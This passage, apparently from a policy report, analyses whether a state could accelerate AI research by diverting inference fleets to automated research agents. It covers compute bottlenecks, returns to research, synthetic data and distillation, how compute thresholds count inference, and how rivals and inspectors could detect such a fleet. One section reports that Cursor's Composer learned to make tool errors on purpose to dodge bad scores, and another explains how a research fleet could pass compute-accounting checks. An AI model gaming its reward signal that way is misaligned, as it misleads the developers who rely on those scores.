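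The researchers agreed more about which work would benefit most. Small experiments take more effort to code than to run, so many agents could run far more of them. Large experiments would gain less, because companies have usually fixed most of the bugs at smaller scales. One researcher said that fine-tuning uses little compute and is limited more by talent than by chips, so agents could produce many specialized models. The same researcher expected agents to find better prompts and scaffolds. A state could work on prompts and scaffolds even under the strict reading.

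But small experiments can mislead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one researcher suggested it might not improve GPT-2. A lab that tested the method only on small models might have dropped it.

The scenario assumes better conditions than a state would have. The copies ran on extra chips, so they took none from experiments, and the compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. A state with a fixed fleet would have neither advantage. The copies were also as skilled as the employees they replaced, but current agents are less skilled than those employees at research that requires judgment. Forethought also found the five researchers through its interviewers' professional contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress. A state should therefore probably expect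 less than the 2 to 20 times from the same increase in labor.

### Whether thinking can replace testing

In economics, the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough extra labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labor becomes almost useless once compute runs short.

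Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each observation they estimated research compute K, the number of employees H, the average wage w and the price of compute r. If companies keep their costs down, then

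ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

σ measures how far companies shift toward compute when it becomes cheaper relative to labor. Compute became much cheaper over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes.

They then tried a version in which progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute used to train a leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements, so more labor would add nothing to progress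 without more near-frontier experiments.

The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also fits poorly with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs, although the two figures may define training differently.

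The baseline estimate is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. The second version's estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

Software progress could speed up greatly even if research labour and compute are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. But in its worked example, where σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still speed up software progress about 30-fold. The state would therefore need to know how far below 1 σ is, because a dangerous acceleration is possible at 0.8 but not at zero.

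If progress does require near-frontier experiments, a state that avoids large training runs has a serious problem. Consider a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A tenth of OpenAI's inference fleet performs about 10²⁴ operations a day, which would allow the following experiments if no agents were running:

| Size of experiment relative to the full model | Computation | Time on a tenth of the fleet |
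|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 days each |
| One thousandth | 10²³ FLOP | 10 a day |
| One ten-thousandth | 10²² FLOP | 100 a day |

An experiment at a tenth of full size would use more computation than all of DeepSeek-R1's training, so the state would be doing the kind of training run it had set out to avoid. Experiments at a thousandth of full size would still need approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

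The route therefore works best if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu model this with a factor x, which would be 1,000 if an experiment a thousandth the size were equally informative. A fixed x does not change their conditions for an explosion, but agents that steadily got better at extrapolating from small experiments would loosen the constraint. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some extrapolations from very small models and that further research might improve them.

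### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues also work through a case with no compute limit at all. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the effective amount of research labor. They assume that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much progress increases with labor, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more labor. If inference becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can run twice as many agents. The model therefore includes the equation E = kA, where E is labor, A is the level of software, and k is a constant.

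They apply the same equation to more efficient training, which produces better researchers rather than more of them. This assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Only the inference case fits the strict reading of "without a new training run", because the training case requires new models.

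Substituting kA for E, and writing c for k^λ, gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues define the returns to research effort as r = λ/β, so r must be above 1 for growth to speed up. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one take longer, and progress slows.

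For the values of λ and β they use Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three subfields of AI. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings. With 4.5 months for the first doubling, the recent pace for training efficiency, the first nine take

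4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Less than two months later, the equation gives infinite progress, so it must fail at some point. Nobody knows whether it would fail before or after the tenfold speedup.

The value of λ looks too high for this purpose. Economists usually keep it at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, and the 900-fold increase in Forethought's interviews would multiply it by about 14,000. The researchers interviewed expected a speedup of 2 to 20 times. Chan and colleagues warn that such equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of labor.

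A lower λ would slow the acceleration, even though it could leave r unchanged because estimates of λ and β tend to move together. The table keeps r at about 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months |

It is uncertain whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, but their 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research labor by counting the authors who had published in each subfield, which is a crude guide to how much work people did.

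Two assumptions matter even more for a state using current models. The 17 months start only once AI has fully automated AI research, which no company has done, and the equation leaves out experiment compute. According to the summary of Ho and Whitfill's post, including experiment compute at a weight of two thirds cuts the returns to about a third of their value, which puts them below 1.

Past estimates of r may also be too high because compute was growing quickly. Some improvements help only large models, so researchers may have credited software with gains that depended on bigger training runs. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought large gains at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small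 scale. A state confined to small models might get only the slower rate. However, companies may have found methods that favor large models because they were looking for them, and a state with different incentives might search for others.

Other omissions may instead make the loop look weaker than it is. Most estimates of r leave out progress in post-training and scaffolds. The assumption that E = kA may also undervalue more capable agents, since more researchers can't always substitute for better ones.

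A state that froze its training compute would also start with slower AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress and growing compute accounts for the other half. If so, software progress would have to be twice as fast to maintain the old overall pace, and making it ten times as fast would make overall progress only five times as fast.

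### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and eight other economists, including Whitfill and Wu, measured the loop as it already exists at the companies, where people still do much of the research. They asked whether it could sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute. A state with a fixed fleet would be in a similar position.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where making training 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. They estimate that the loop would just sustain itself if each point increased research effort by about 15 percent. At that rate, 6.5 points would increase research effort about 2.7-fold, which they assume would eventually produce another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

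To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That averages about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that each point has been adding more to research than it used to, so the loop could be stronger today than the average suggests.

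The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Technical workers in a METR survey reported smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. The loop would then have to be roughly 3 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself, a range that overlaps Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

A higher estimate of algorithmic progress reverses the result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms and research inputs both tripled each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold yearly progress when post-training and other methods are included. With that estimate and the same inputs, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent per point would exceed.

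In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. This is compatible with METR's figures, since if AI accounts for 80 percent of the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. Anthropic also says that its current trend leads to AI that builds its own successor only if the trend continues far enough and there is "enough compute".

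Below the threshold, research on a fixed fleet would slow down gradually, though it could first speed up for a while in what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, agents can at most double its speed. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit when agents can improve only one of two necessary processes. Like Kapoor and his co-authors, Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making inference faster.

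Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts this kind of friction throughout AI research. It expects loss and repetition to increase as developers add agents and compute, making progress look closer to linear than exponential. A temporary speedup could still make the next training run cheaper.

### The time each round takes

Chan and colleagues' equation also treats progress as continuous, although research advances in rounds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one. He shows that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink toward zero quickly enough. If they stay the same, progress can still accelerate dramatically, but capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round.

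Ord illustrates this with an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years they would have completed infinitely many doublings. He thinks that in reality each kind of round of improvement would reach a minimum length.

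That minimum depends on what is being improved. Replacing a chip-making technology can take decades, improving pretraining takes months, and changing a scaffold can take seconds. The short rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He considers it very unlikely that a fixed model repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would take off. Under the strict reading, the state would then be left with only fast rounds, which would soon stop helping.

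Longer rounds make the 17-month case harder to achieve. Software quality would have to improve about 360-fold, and 17 months leave time for only five three-month training runs. Each run would have to improve quality more than threefold, compared with about 1.6-fold in three months at today's pace. Short post-training runs could allow many more rounds, but nobody has shown that they could produce gains of that size.

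Ord describes an explosion in stages. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research and shortens each round. Once the rounds can get no shorter, progress settles at a high but steady rate of growth, and it later levels off as the software approaches some limit. Measurements during the early acceleration cannot establish how far it will go, because the loop may later strengthen or weaken.

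*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats discoveries as random events, which adds to the uncertainty about dates. If it is unclear how far the growth exponent lies above the critical value, the average waiting time for an explosion can be infinite even when an explosion is certain to happen eventually. Estimates of r range from below 1 to above it, so a government could not use them to plan a date for its breakout.

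A state could alarm its rivals without a true explosion. Ord, like Hendrycks and colleagues, thinks a steady tenfold speedup would be dangerous enough. Three of the five researchers Forethought interviewed gave estimates that reach tenfold over at least some period, although they were imagining skilled copies that ran on chips of their own.

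## Synthetic data and the point where deployment becomes training

Even if research by a fixed fleet of agents never speeds up much, their output could help train a later model. Chan and colleagues report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of AI progress. They add that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems more capable than themselves. Developers have therefore turned to synthetic data in mathematics and coding, and an inference fleet could produce large amounts of it without changing any weights.

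### How attempts become training material

Suppose a state collects a million programming problems, each with a set of tests, and has its model write ten solutions to each. A program runs the tests and deletes every solution that fails. The state then trains the model on the remaining solutions, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones. The model can learn from its own output because the tests add information about which solutions were good.

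On the token-based estimate, a tenth of OpenAI's fleet can write about 10¹² tokens a day. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a small model (1.7 billion parameters) trained on 36 trillion tokens. The fleet could write that much in 36 days, or in about a year if the tests rejected nine tenths of its output. Quality is probably harder to achieve than quantity. Ord notes that the internet holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4, and he thinks developers are short of good text rather than text in general.

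For work no program can check, Ord suggests having a model write many essays, edit them intensively, rate them for originality and accuracy, and keep the best. A model could also grade human writing and discard the worst. Both methods rely on the model's judgment, which was the weak point of the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested.

After a year of generating data, the state's model would be no more capable than before until somebody used the data to update its weights, apart from any help the agents got from reading the files. Generating training data therefore fails the strict reading of "without a new training run". It fits the middle reading if the state uses the data for short post-training, and the loose reading if the state saves it for a large run. The state can put off that choice for as long as it likes.

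### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model to directly give the answers that a slower system reached through long reasoning or search. The slower system can be the same model in a scaffold that uses a lot of compute. The developer records only the questions and final answers, and trains the model on those pairs.

Distilling a scaffold's answers into the model could save a state a lot of computation. Suppose the scaffold uses 80 times as much inference as an ordinary answer, and the state distills a million of its answers. Training on an answer takes about three times as much computation as writing it, so the whole process takes as much computation as 83 million ordinary answers. Each later answer saves the equivalent of 79 ordinary answers, so the state makes up the computation it used after about 1.05 million answers. For comparison, ChatGPT handles billions of messages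 a day. If the distilled model really matched the scaffold, a state that refused to update its weights would give up an improvement that takes very little computation.

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that started with no knowledge of how to play well. In each round, two copies of its network played 25,000 games, searching through possible moves before choosing one. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favored and who won each game. The improved network guided a better search in the next round. Ord's figures imply that the program went through about 1,160 rounds in 40 days, or one every 50 minutes. It took 36 hours to surpass the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol.

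But even after distillation, the program played much better with search. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, the final version scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are in the low 3,000s, so the network alone played at a professional level, and the extra inference used for search added more than 2,000 points.

Go also has a perfect checker, because the rules determine who won. Ord warns that with language models the process might level off quickly, need a larger model in each round, or take years of engineering. It might also work only in areas such as mathematics and coding. He cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1. That would be one step of this kind, but a single step would be weak evidence that hundreds would work.

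### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating a batch of attempts and using their scores to update the model's weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) explains that each update changes the model, so the developer has to keep generating new attempts instead of reusing old ones.

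Each attempt is inference, and only the update is training in the narrow sense. The split of computation between the two depends mainly on how many attempts the developer discards.

A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to write a token, a standard estimate that *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) also uses. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, by a formula in the Commission's guidelines, because the developer must run the model on the token and then work backward to find how each weight should change. If the model writes k answers for every one that the developer uses, generation's share of the computation is

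2k / (2k + 6) = k / (k + 3)

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote 4,096 answers, 16 to each of 256 problems, before each round of updates. For realism, the table assumes that the developers trained on the same number of answers, averaging 6,000 tokens (the average target length in the paper's main run). The table then varies how many answers the model had to write to get those 4,096.

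| Answers written per answer used | Generation | Update | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 25% |
| 3 | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 50% |
| 10 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 77% |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 97% |

Real projects fall at both ends of this range. *INTELLECT-2* reports about 4.5 times as much computation for inference as for training, which puts inference at 82 percent of the total. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, experimented with much smaller models that wrote only two answers per problem. Their best runs spent about 72 percent of the computation on updates when simple rules scored the answers, and about 44 percent when another model did. Scoring with a model is also inference, so inference took up more than half in the second case.

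Generation accounts for a larger share of training time than of computation. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it took roughly 70, 85 and more than 90 percent of the time in each training step, and they measured 49 to 58 percent themselves on shorter answers. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 91 percent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 percent for a coding model. Memory speed limits how fast a model can generate an answer, but during an update the chips can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. Some chips also sit idle during generation while the longest answers finish.

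A state could therefore run a reinforcement learning program in which its chips spent most of their time on inference, but the program could still be large. Ord reports that xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, approximately 10²⁶ FLOP. A tenth of OpenAI's inference fleet would take about 100 days to do that much computation. At that scale, post-training is itself a large training run, so the middle reading no longer applies. Ord adds that Grok 4 did not seem to improve much despite this computation.

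### A fleet that feeds a small training cluster

The chips that generate answers don't have to be near the chips that update the weights. For INTELLECT-2, volunteers around the world generated answers on their own machines and uploaded them to a separate training cluster. After each round of updates, the developers sent out 62 gigabytes of new weights, which took 14 minutes on average. Meanwhile, the volunteers' machines kept generating answers with older weights. In tests on a small model, training worked equally well when the answers came from weights up to four steps old.

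A state could copy this arrangement, using its inference fleet to generate answers and a much smaller cluster to update the model. Data centers have far better network connections than volunteers, although a frontier model would have more weights to send. This division of labor worked for INTELLECT-2, but the gains were small. The model improved on its starting model's score from 76.6 to 78.8 on a mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, while its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The developers attribute the small gains partly to the starting model, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

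Some commercial services already update their models while customers use them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into scores and updates the weights of its Composer model. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, 2.28 percent more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Such a service has no clear date on which deployment ends and training begins. A state that took over a fleet of copies of such a model would lose the customer feedback, but could replace it with problems that a program can score.

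### What compute thresholds count

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. Inference at deployment makes rules based on training compute less informative, because it can let a model below the threshold perform like one above it. Ord suggests either adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, or testing what models can do with a large inference budget. He does not recommend dropping thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute.

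EU law counts inference during training toward a regulatory threshold, but Ord points out that it requires oversight only when a developer places the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market includes some internal use, such as running it in a process essential to a service for customers. Secretly running many copies of a model for research would probably not count.

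A recital of the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a developer that trains on synthetic data unavailable to the public must count the compute used to generate it, including compute for discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

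The guidelines also exempt several activities that resemble the work of a diverted fleet. Developers may leave out the computation behind public synthetic data, the original training of a model they distill from, and research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". It isn't clear how that last exemption would apply to agents that do the research and feed the results straight into the next training program.

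American state laws are less specific. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The bill text from the New York State Senate has nearly the same definition, and neither definition mentions synthetic data. Computing "for" reinforcement learning plausibly includes generating the model's attempts, since the process can't run without them. It is less clear whether the threshold counts the computing a fleet used months earlier to generate data for ordinary fine-tuning.

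New York's original law would have closed part of this gap. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the law as also covering smaller models that developers trained on a frontier model or its output. Legislators later removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A distilled model now falls under the law only if its own training passes the threshold.

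The counting rule can greatly change the total. Suppose a tenth of OpenAI's fleet generates data for ten days, using 10²⁵ operations, and the state trains on one token in every hundred. The update takes about 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the EU's method, generating the data would by itself bring the model to the systemic-risk threshold. A rule that counted only updates would record about 3 percent as much. If the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues worked that way, it would require approval for the update but would not ban it. These laws regulate companies, so a state that wants to restrain a rival could use them mainly as models for an agreement.

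### Where generated data stops helping

Even with a perfect checker, a model learns little from problems that are much too easy or much too hard. The form of reinforcement learning used for INTELLECT-2 compares a model's answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing if they all get the same score. In one test, a smaller model barely improved until the developers removed the problems it solved too often or almost never. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a set of 16 answers contains a success less than 2 percent of the time, and the other 98 percent of sets are wasted. A large fleet can waste more attempts than a company serving customers can, but it still needs a supply of problems near the limit of the model's ability.

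A flawed checker does more damage here than in a search with fixed weights, because training teaches the model to exploit the flaw. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed and fixed both problems, partly by watching how real users were affected. A sealed government project would have fewer outside users to help reveal such problems.

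Mistakes can also build up when a model is repeatedly trained on its own output. If each round makes 2 percent of the correct answers wrong and nothing fixes the earlier mistakes, about 18 percent of the answers are wrong after ten rounds. Rare but useful approaches may disappear too, because a limited sample of a model's output contains few of them, and a model trained on that sample produces even fewer. Reliable checking and fresh human data both slow this decline, so it should be mildest in mathematics, where answers are easier to check, and worst in open-ended research.

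Repeated reinforcement learning may also make training less stable. The INTELLECT-2 paper compares two models built on the same pretrained model, and the one that had already been through reinforcement learning became unstable sooner when trained further. The paper suggests that models may get harder to train after several rounds, which would limit how long a state could keep improving one model through post-training. This is only one comparison, and limiting the size of each update delayed the instability.

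In some fields, a model's outputs have to be checked with physical experiments. Chan and colleagues expect advances in biology to rely more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive, whereas agents doing AI research can test many changes quickly. If a laboratory needed a week to check a batch of predictions, a model could complete at most 52 rounds a year, while AlphaGo Zero completed 29 a day. More inference chips would let the model propose more experiments in each round, but the state would need more laboratories to run them.

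## What a rival could see

Biology laboratories take up space and order supplies, which gives rivals something to look for. Agents doing AI research would work inside existing data centers that already run models around the clock, so a rival would have to notice a change in how they are used. A large training run, by contrast, often begins with new buildings or a newly connected cluster.

### Satellite images and power use

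Satellite images show construction well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites, Khazna's Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The activity visible at the sites did not always match the companies' announcements, so the images provided an independent check on official schedules. Rivals could watch for months as a state built a new campus for a large training run, but satellite images would show no new construction if the state reassigned chips in finished buildings instead.

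A data center's location is a clue to its purpose. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* describes training sites as large campuses with dense power and cooling systems, and inference sites as buildings in or near cities, where short connections give users quick answers. An analyst who relied on this difference would correctly classify a diverted fleet as an inference fleet but would miss the diversion, because the fleet runs inference both before and after it.

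Power data have the same weakness, because chips would draw about as much power running agents as serving customers. The 48,000 H100s in a tenth of OpenAI's fleet would draw roughly 70 megawatts either way, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip with its share of servers and cooling. The daily pattern might change, because agents would keep running at night, when customers use less. Suppose a commercial fleet's power use normally falls by 40 percent at night. If a tenth of the fleet ran agents at a constant rate, the fall would shrink only to 36 percent, and a popular discount for overnight jobs could have the same effect.

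A large training run on the same chips might not use more power either, but its power use would follow a different pattern. Chips in a training run calculate and then exchange gradients in step, so the power used by thousands of them rises and falls together. A precise meter at the site might detect this, but satellite images could not.

### Customers and contracts

Customers might notice a diversion before any intelligence agency did. A company that diverted a tenth of its inference chips might answer more slowly, tighten usage limits, raise prices or turn away new business. Canceled contracts would be the strongest sign, because a company has good reasons to keep its large customers, and those it dropped might well complain.

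But a fast-growing company could make up the loss. If its inference capacity doubles every year and it gives up a tenth, the capacity left for customers returns to its previous level in less than two months.

Poor service also has many innocent causes. Suppose, for illustration, that a service gets noticeably worse in 30 percent of ordinary quarters and in 90 percent of quarters when a government is diverting chips from it. A rival that initially put the chance of a diversion at 1 percent should raise its estimate to only about 3 percent after seeing bad service. Commercial signs would therefore mainly help a rival decide where to look harder.

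A large training run leaves commercial traces earlier than running many copies of existing models does, and in different places, such as orders for chips, network equipment and electricity. If a company trains on chips it already uses for research, its customers may notice nothing.

### The movements of researchers

In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to warn Stalin. Silence is less informative in AI because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. They used to publish more. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on scaling in 2022.

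A government without a cooperative AI company would have to recruit researchers, and rivals could notice a group of well-known people leaving their jobs. With a company's help, it might not have to move anyone, because a few hundred people could direct thousands of agents from their usual desks. A training run at a new site would require engineers to connect the chips and keep them working, so transferring those engineers would be a more specific sign of a training run.

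### Espionage inside companies

A spy inside the company could learn what the agents were working on. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies remarkably lax and note that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development. IAPS doubts that American companies can stop China from following their technical progress.

A spy could learn the date, size and location of a large training run from one planning document. The most important fact about a research fleet is how much people still direct it, and the evidence for that may be scattered across thousands of task records. Even the people involved may not agree. OpenAI's researchers, for example, gave different accounts of how much Codex had contributed to the main ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

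The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold adds in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spying could itself cause a crisis. An agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it too, so a government that catches one may assume the agent came to steal. A government may also spread false information to make its project look less advanced. For readers who favor MAIM, IAPS lists one way to keep projects visible. Companies could stop short of the strictest level of cybersecurity, though that would also make them easier to steal from.

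Arnold's main example of an intelligence failure is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He takes it as evidence that a rival watching chips and data centers can miss an important algorithmic advance. Lack of attention was probably part of the problem, since DeepSeek had published a technical report on the underlying model a few weeks earlier, something a developer running a secret fleet would not do.

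### Required disclosures

A large training run may pass a reporting threshold or lead to a new product, and either can start a legal process that produces documents. A company that only gives an existing model more research to do may avoid both.

Even where rules cover internal use, an assessment becomes outdated when the developer improves the scaffold, adds ten times as many chips or gives the models a new assignment. Regulators also depend on the company for nearly all the facts. OpenAI's figures on agent-workdays are close to what a rival would want to know, but OpenAI publishes them voluntarily and could stop.

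A post on Noahpinion recommends that frontier companies publish information about how far they have automated AI research. This would help outside experts follow the trend, but it would be less useful to a rival government, because a company working secretly for its own government might publish false figures or claim an exemption.

Under a limit on research computing, diverting compute to research would itself be a violation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing their interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of a rule that companies use 80 percent of their compute for customers and 20 percent for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100 equivalents, so the rule would let it use about 220,000 for research, although some 620,000 were doing something other than inference. Diverting a tenth of its inference fleet would shift only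 about 4 percent of the total, so auditors would need to measure the split quite precisely. They would also have to separate inference for customers from inference for the company's own agents.

### The dispute over observability

Arnold argues that states watching each other's AI projects will make dangerous mistakes, raising false alarms and missing real advances. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. It might also overlook a new model architecture and respond too late. He thinks algorithms, architectures and more efficient use of data may reveal as much about progress as chips and buildings do, but they are much harder to observe. A fleet diverted to running copies of existing models on AI research would mainly produce advances of this kind.

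A rival could already raise a false alarm, because companies such as OpenAI run many research agents as part of their normal business. From outside, it would be hard to tell whether a government or a company was running the agents. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, many with several sites, so a rival would have to make this judgment repeatedly.

MIRI makes the related objection that AI speeds up research a little more with each new model, and that a state can keep taking small steps, none of which seems to justify a response. After testing a model, developers can extend its abilities with new scaffolds in ways they did not fully foresee, and a foreign government would have to judge the same changes from a distance.

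MIRI also finds a circular argument in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But that threat is weak if a rival needs inspections to tell whether a state has crossed the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. In their view, states would spy on and threaten each other even without MAIM, and MAIM gives them reasons to move toward inspections. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that a rival could recognize a research fleet.

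Their better answer is that a recursion would take months to years. IAPS similarly argues that China would have time to notice the trend as American companies scaled up automated research. It admits that a large algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise China. It also admits that many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might misread good information. IAPS also notes that if the takeoff were very slow, the leader might never gain a decisive advantage.

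More time helps a rival that has some chance of learning the truth. If it has a 10 percent chance of finding good evidence each month, independent of earlier months, its chance of having found some is about 5 percent after two weeks, 47 percent after six months and 92 percent after two years. But a rival with no source inside the project could still know little more after two years than it did at the start.

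The IAPS argument is strongest when progress involves growing data centers and successive new models. Under the loose reading, a state would eventually have to train a model, which would give rivals another chance to notice. Under the strict reading, the chips and weights stay the same, so if the project takes longer, rivals may see only more months of what looks like ordinary service.

### What inspectors could verify

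States could agree to inspections instead of relying on spies. Inspectors would then have to determine whether a data center's declarations about its work are true, whether that work follows the rules, whether the site does any large amount of undeclared work, and whether the state has other data centers it has not declared.

Specialists propose several layers of checks, so that if one fails, the others still work. Security features built into chips could record their use. Separate devices could monitor the chips or the network. Site inspections, interviews and whistleblower protections would add another layer.

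Most of these proposals focus on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that an agreement should ideally ban dangerous development and deployment directly, but that people don't understand the dangers well enough to write such a rule. It therefore proposes that inspectors look for large training runs instead. They would first set aside chips that could not support such a run, then check the rest. Inspectors might well check a commercial inference fleet, but it would pass even while its agents were doing AI research.

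Telling training from inference is easier than finding out what a model is being used for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that cloud providers can probably tell the two apart with data they already have. But providers usually cannot learn much about what a customer is doing with a model unless they look at confidential code or data.

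*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting. A developer provides verifiable receipts for all its jobs to show that none belonged to a large training run, and that together they account for the full capacity of its data centers, leaving no room for a hidden run. A research fleet could pass this check, since all its jobs would be inference.

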